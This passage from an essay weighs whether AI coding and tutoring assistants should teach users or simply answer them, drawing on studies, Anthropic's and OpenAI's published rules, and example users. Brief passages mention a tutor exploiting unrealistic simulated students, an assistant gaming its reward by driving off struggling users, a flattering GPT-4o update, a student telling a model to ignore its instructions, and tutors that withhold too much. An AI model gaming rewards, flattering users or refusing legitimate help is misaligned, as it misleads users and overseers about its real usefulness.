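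Ellis and colleagues had 18 programmers work on competition problems for 15 minutes with an Empower assistant and 15 minutes with an ordinary one whose suggestions had a length limit. They used a threshold of about 0.06, much looser than in the example, so the Empower assistant made riskier suggestions. Most of the programmers (78%) preferred it. Its suggestions were fewer and shorter, and the programmers accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary assistant's. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. The study did not test the programmers without an assistant afterwards, so the Empower assistant's effect on their skill is unknown.

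Giving people more choices now is a different aim from making them more capable on their own later. A wheelchair lets a person reach many more places but doesn't strengthen their legs. The mitt in constraint-induced movement therapy limits what a person can do for two weeks so that they may be able to do more later. Empower's formula does not include what the programmer could do without the assistant.

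The two aims conflict most for beginners. A language model trained on millions of loops can predict how a loop ends, so Empower would write the ending. But a beginner who never writes loop endings gets no practice at avoiding off-by-one errors. An experienced programmer might lose little and would keep practising design. Predictable code can also be wrong. If most programs use a certain interpolation method, the assistant will supply it even where the convention is to use a different one, and the programmer may never notice the choice.

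### When teaching is worth its cost

An assistant that taught at every opportunity would waste a lot of people's time. Even for a skill that meets the criteria for keeping it in practice, teaching should pay for itself, which it does when

- errors to be caught unaided × rise in detection × cost of a missed error > cost of teaching

Suppose, using invented numbers, that teaching adds 10 hours to a project and increases by 15 percentage points the share of errors a reviewer catches unaided. If a missed error takes 5 hours to fix, teaching saves an average of 0.15 × 5, or 0.75 hours, for each error that someone has to catch unaided. Teaching therefore saves more time than it adds once there are more than 10 / 0.75, or about 13, such errors.

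| Change to the example | Teaching pays above about |
|---|---|
| None | 13 errors |
| Detection rises by only 5 points | 40 errors |
| A missed error costs 1 hour | 67 errors |
| A missed error costs 40 hours | 2 errors |

Only the errors that the assistant misses count toward the case for teaching. If a project has 100 errors and the assistant finds 80, the remaining 20 justify the teaching. If a better assistant finds 90, the remaining 10 don't justify it unless they are unusually serious. The 15 points also have to apply to the errors that the assistant misses, not to bugs that it always finds.

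Whether the teaching is worthwhile depends on whose time is counted. A software company may spend 1 hour on a missed error while its customers lose 5, so teaching that looks wasteful to the company could be worthwhile overall. The calculation also leaves out later projects, where the reviewer will still have some of the skill, and other uses of the 10 hours, such as improving automated tests.

The same calculation could set the weights in a reward, where Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had to try different values. With 20 errors to catch unaided, at 5 hours per error, each percentage point of detection is worth 20 × 0.01 × 5, or 1 hour. A developer could subtract the hours that teaching takes and add one hour for each point gained on a later test. In the example, teaching takes 10 hours and raises detection by 15 points, so its reward would be 15 − 10, or 5 hours. Someone would still have to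 give the test.

### What could go wrong, and how to test for it

Simulated students may not learn the way people do. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a tutor can exploit an unrealistic student without anyone noticing. Even the chess players simulated by Yang and colleagues may be too easy to teach. They were judged partly on how often they switched to the correct move after advice, which they did 91% of the time. But the records did not show how the real players would have responded to that advice, so a simulated player that was slow to understand, as a real one might be, would score worse.

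*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) checks simulated students' replies against real tutoring conversations. A more demanding check would be whether a simulated student improves most with the tutors that helped people most. Northcutt and colleagues have published their conversations and people's scores before and after, so a simulated student could go through the same lessons. If it failed the check, developers should not train on it. Eduardo's simulated student might well fail, because it gained between 0.19 and 0.29 with every competent tutor and still gained 0.13 or 0.14 with two that gave away most answers.

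Tutors can also withhold too much. In the LearnLM trial, 44% of the human tutors' changes to messages were to adjust the pace so as not to exasperate the pupil. One tutor described a pupil who had the right answer but wanted to leave after being asked yet again to explain why. Penalizing a model heavily for giving answers encourages it to withhold too much. In the tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, a version of LearnLM gave away the solution in under 1% of conversations, but raised the simulated student's solve rate by only 4 points. Researchers could randomly assign people to get the full answer after one failed attempt, after three or never, and test everyone a month later. They would have to include the people who gave up, because otherwise a tutor that drove away all but the keenest learners would look effective.

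An assistant may misjudge what its user can do. If it overestimates a code reviewer because it has mostly seen work it helped with, its hints will be too vague. If it underestimates them, it will explain things they already know. A developer could measure this by occasionally giving the reviewer a planted bug to find alone, after the assistant has estimated the chance that they will find it. If the estimates are accurate, reviewers should find about 70% of the bugs to which the assistant gives a 70% chance. The tests have to come at random, because reviewers who choose when to be tested will probably do so when they expect to find the bug.

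Finally, people can switch to a tool that just gives answers, though some may not want to. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a survey of 330 students, 65.6% said they would want hints from an AI tutor and only 3% wanted the answer. But what people say in a survey may not predict what they do when they have a deadline. In Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment, most people who had an assistant mainly wanted answers.

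A realistic trial would let people choose which assistant to use. Researchers could randomly offer half of a company's reviewers a teaching assistant alongside the ordinary one, record with their consent which they used, and test everyone's unaided reviewing after six months. The comparison should include everyone offered the teaching assistant, even those who stopped using it in the first week. Developers should likewise include users who leave when they compute the reward for training. Otherwise, an assistant could raise its score by driving away the people who find the work hardest.

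## Developers' published rules, and who decides which skills to keep

A reviewer whose company offers only the ordinary assistant gets its default behavior. The assistant's developer therefore makes a decision about users' skills, even if that decision is to leave the matter to users. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and both documents touch on this decision.

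### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their genuine interest, but accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to get better at the task, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them.

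Anthropic also compares trust in AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people can rely on without checking everything. It considers such trust healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust changes with its reliability. The second condition is hard to meet in code review, because a reviewer who can no longer recognise a wrong interpolation method won't notice that the assistant keeps missing that mistake too. Someone else has to test whether the assistant catches it.

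It is also hard to know what a person would endorse on reflection. The students in the Turkish trial who used the unrestricted chatbot did not realise they had learned less, so many would presumably have endorsed relying on it. Reflection helps only if people know how their skills have changed, and Claude usually doesn't know that either.

According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible replies. This could offset some of the bias toward complete answers in users' ratings. But a ranking, like a rating, is an opinion about a reply and doesn't measure what the person can later do alone.

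OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it around five values in October 2026, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That description fits both a programmer who learns to debug and one who launches a product using code they could not have written. OpenAI had already told its models in 2025 not to foster emotional reliance, but people can also lose skills by relying on an assistant they have no emotional attachment to.

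*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to teaching. OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", because it fails people in situations they did not anticipate. It also criticises a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because this risks paternalism. A model should instead consider how the user might respond to missing information or a chance to think again. It can raise these points, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. OpenAI gives the example of an angry email that the sender might regret.

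If the user is a code reviewer, this would seem to let the model mention that it found every bug in the last 20 changes and ask whether the reviewer wants to look first next time. It would not let the model secretly hold back a bug to make the reviewer practise.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. The angry email does seem easy, since the sender may well regret it by the next morning. A request for one more bug fix is harder, because it is reasonable and leaves the user nothing to regret, and any loss of skill comes from hundreds of such requests.

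### Who can change a default

OpenAI (2025) ranks the rules in the Model Spec by who can override them, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version keeps this ranking essentially unchanged.

| Level of a rule | What can override it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | An explicit instruction from the company that built the product |
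| User | An explicit instruction from the user or that company |
| Guideline | An explicit instruction, or context such as the user's history |

OpenAI prefers to put as many rules as possible at the lowest level, to avoid paternalism. It says that guidelines should predictably settle questions such as whether a plain request for code should get a detailed explanation or just code that runs. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

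If a default in favour of teaching were only a guideline, an assistant could drop it because of a user's history, without the user deciding to change it. The people who most often ask for complete answers would lose it first. OpenAI has a stronger default for objectivity. Newsroom America reports that users can ask the model to take a particular side, but the model should not infer that preference from a guess about what they want to hear. Developers could set a similar default in favour of teaching for people who have said they want to learn. Those people could go back to plain answers by asking, but the assistant would not switch because of a few impatient messages.

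The companies that build products on a model also outrank their users. An early version of the Model Spec, from 2024, gives the example of a tutoring service that tells the model to give hints. When a student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model still gives only hints. A hospital or software company could set a similar rule for its staff, who then wouldn't decide for themselves whether to get hints or answers.

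### Study modes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added learning modes to their assistants in 2025. ChatGPT's study mode asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks what the student has understood. Google's Guided Learning takes the user through a topic step by step, and Claude's learning mode tries to draw out the user's own reasoning. Users had to turn each mode on when it became generally available, and they could turn study mode off in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic also added a learning style to Claude Code, its programming agent, which leaves some short pieces of code for the programmer to write.

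OpenAI built study mode from written instructions instead of training a separate model, and acknowledged at launch that this would make its behaviour somewhat inconsistent. Judging by the guided tutor in the Turkish trial, which also relied on instructions, a study mode won't necessarily teach people more than ordinary practice.

An optional mode doesn't bother people who only want a result. But it mostly reaches people who already suspect they are losing or missing something, and it works only while they leave it on.

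### Evidence of what the models do

Neither company claims that its models always follow its rules. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic says it will be open about the ways Claude departs from its constitution, for example in the reports it publishes on its models.

*SpecEval* (2025) checked models against their own developers' rules. The researchers generated prompts aimed at each rule and used models to judge the replies. Across 16 models from six developers, they found inconsistencies of up to 20%. They also cite an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. Such a model seems unlikely to ask users to try a problem first.

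*HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), comes closer to testing support for learning. Language models wrote simulated requests and graded assistants' replies on six tendencies, including encouraging learning. Overall support for people's agency was low to moderate and varied considerably between developers. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding attempts to influence users' values. More capable models did not consistently score higher, though all the models tested are now out of date.

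Both tests grade replies, and the results of Northcutt and colleagues suggest that such grades poorly predict what people learn. Models can apparently hold back when told to, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on TutorMoments, but that is weak evidence of how they treat someone who has given no instructions.

Researchers could test assistants by sending each one the same faulty function three times, once with a note that the user needs it working tonight, once with a note that the user is trying to learn to debug, and once with no note. A model that followed Anthropic's rule would fix the bug for the first user and guide the second toward finding it. People disagree about how to treat the user who leaves no note.

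### Whether to teach people who have not asked

One argument for letting users decide which skills to keep is that adults let skills go all the time, and few people think a calculator should make its owner practise long division. On this view, someone who asks for working code has decided how to spend their own time, and giving them a lesson they didn't request treats them like a child. OpenAI similarly cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as a reason for having its models follow instructions even when some people might disagree with the result. Another worry is that if a few companies decided which skills their users should practise, they would have the power to shape what a large part of the population can do.

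Assistants that do more teaching take more of their users' time, and there is still only weak evidence that experts lose skills by using AI or that these assistants teach more than ordinary practice does. Anyone who wants to override a user's choice should have better evidence.

If people misjudge what they are losing, that is a reason to inform them rather than decide for them. Such misjudgment is the usual objection to letting people decide, and endoscopists as well as students seem to make this mistake. Maier and colleagues gave their participants feedback that informed them and left the decision to them.

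Information isn't always enough, though. The chess players kept pressing the button although they knew it was bad for their training, and many would have preferred not to have it. Such people could be offered a setting that they turn on before a game and can't undo during it. This would hardly be paternalistic, because they would still make the choice themselves, at a time when they weren't tempted by the easy answer. Taub's patients made a similar commitment when they signed a contract to use the weak arm.

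Another reply is that employers and the public also suffer when a programmer loses a skill. This argument isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't depend on a judgment about what is good for the programmer. It is also the strongest argument for required practice, but it covers only skills that other people depend on, so it doesn't justify interrupting someone who is building a website for their own wedding.

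Defenders of teaching also point out that any default is a choice, since an assistant has to do something when a user asks for code and says nothing else. That is true, but it doesn't show which default is better. An unwanted lesson is easier to correct than a missed one, because the user notices it at once and can ask for the answer, while a user who would have preferred to learn may never notice what they missed. But teaching by default delays and annoys everyone who only wants an answer, and some of them will switch to another assistant.

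For most requests, giving the answer is probably the better default, as long as the assistant occasionally makes it easy for the user to choose something else. For example, it could ask once at the start of a long project whether the user wants to learn the parts they don't know, and remember the reply. Developers have a financial reason not to do even this, since people who can't work without an assistant are likely to keep paying for it, so users and employers have some reason to check a developer's defaults instead of relying on its stated values.

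### Agreeing on a goal

Rehabilitation offers an alternative to both positions. A good therapist works out a goal with the patient, based on the life the patient wants to lead, rather than deciding alone that the patient must regain use of the weak hand or simply following the patient's first request. That goal guides the choice between compensation and recovery. A patient who wants to play the piano again needs to train the hand, while one who mainly wants to live alone may do better with one-handed methods.

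An assistant could also ask what the person wants to be able to do, and with what help. But it knows much less about the person than a therapist, who examines the patient, sees them repeatedly and knows how much time and effort recovery is likely to take. A user's decision not to keep a skill may also affect other people, whereas a stroke patient who decides against training the hand mostly affects their own life.

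Suppose a tourist who is in the country for a week photographs a lunch menu and asks for a translation. The assistant should translate it without adding a language lesson, because the tourist has consented to rely on it for this. If they have a nut allergy, the assistant should warn them that it might have misread an ingredient and suggest asking the waiter, but the allergy is no reason to teach them the language. If the same person later moves to the country and says they want to talk to their neighbours, the assistant should help them learn the language.

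A trainee doctor who asks an AI assistant what is wrong with a patient with chest pain may want only the answer, especially during a night shift. But by joining a training programme, the trainee has already agreed to learn to diagnose patients, and future patients will depend on whether they do. What the trainee agrees to on one night can't cancel that commitment, so the programme and the profession should have a large say in which skills trainees must learn to use unaided. They may also decide to drop some skills as new tools make them unnecessary.

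The needs of the patient with chest pain come first, so nobody should delay urgent treatment to let a trainee practise. In an emergency, the assistant should give its best answer at once, and the trainee can work through the case later. When there is time, the trainee could write down a diagnosis before seeing the assistant's. The hospital can set this rule better than the assistant can, because it knows who is a trainee and who is on call, but it can't enforce the rule if the trainee opens a chatbot on their own phone.

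The third user is an engineer whose job is to review AI-written code. In their own projects, they can hand over as much debugging as they like. At work, the company may be counting on them to catch what the assistant misses, and they can't waive that duty on the customers' behalf. How they keep the skill can still be up to them. They might prefer spending an hour a week finding planted bugs to using an assistant that asks questions during every review. If tests show that both work equally well, the company has no reason to insist on the questions.

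The engineer may also decide that the skill isn't worth keeping. That is a reasonable career choice, but the company then has to stop counting the engineer as a safeguard and find another reviewer or check. The same applies if tests show that practice doesn't help.

The employer's consent doesn't fully settle which skills workers should keep, because a company often bears only part of the damage from its bugs. Large customers can ask for the results of tests taken without AI before they sign a contract, but people whose bank charges them the wrong interest because of a bug can't. A regulator has to set the minimum for skills that protect people with no say in the contract, and the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act do not yet specify one.
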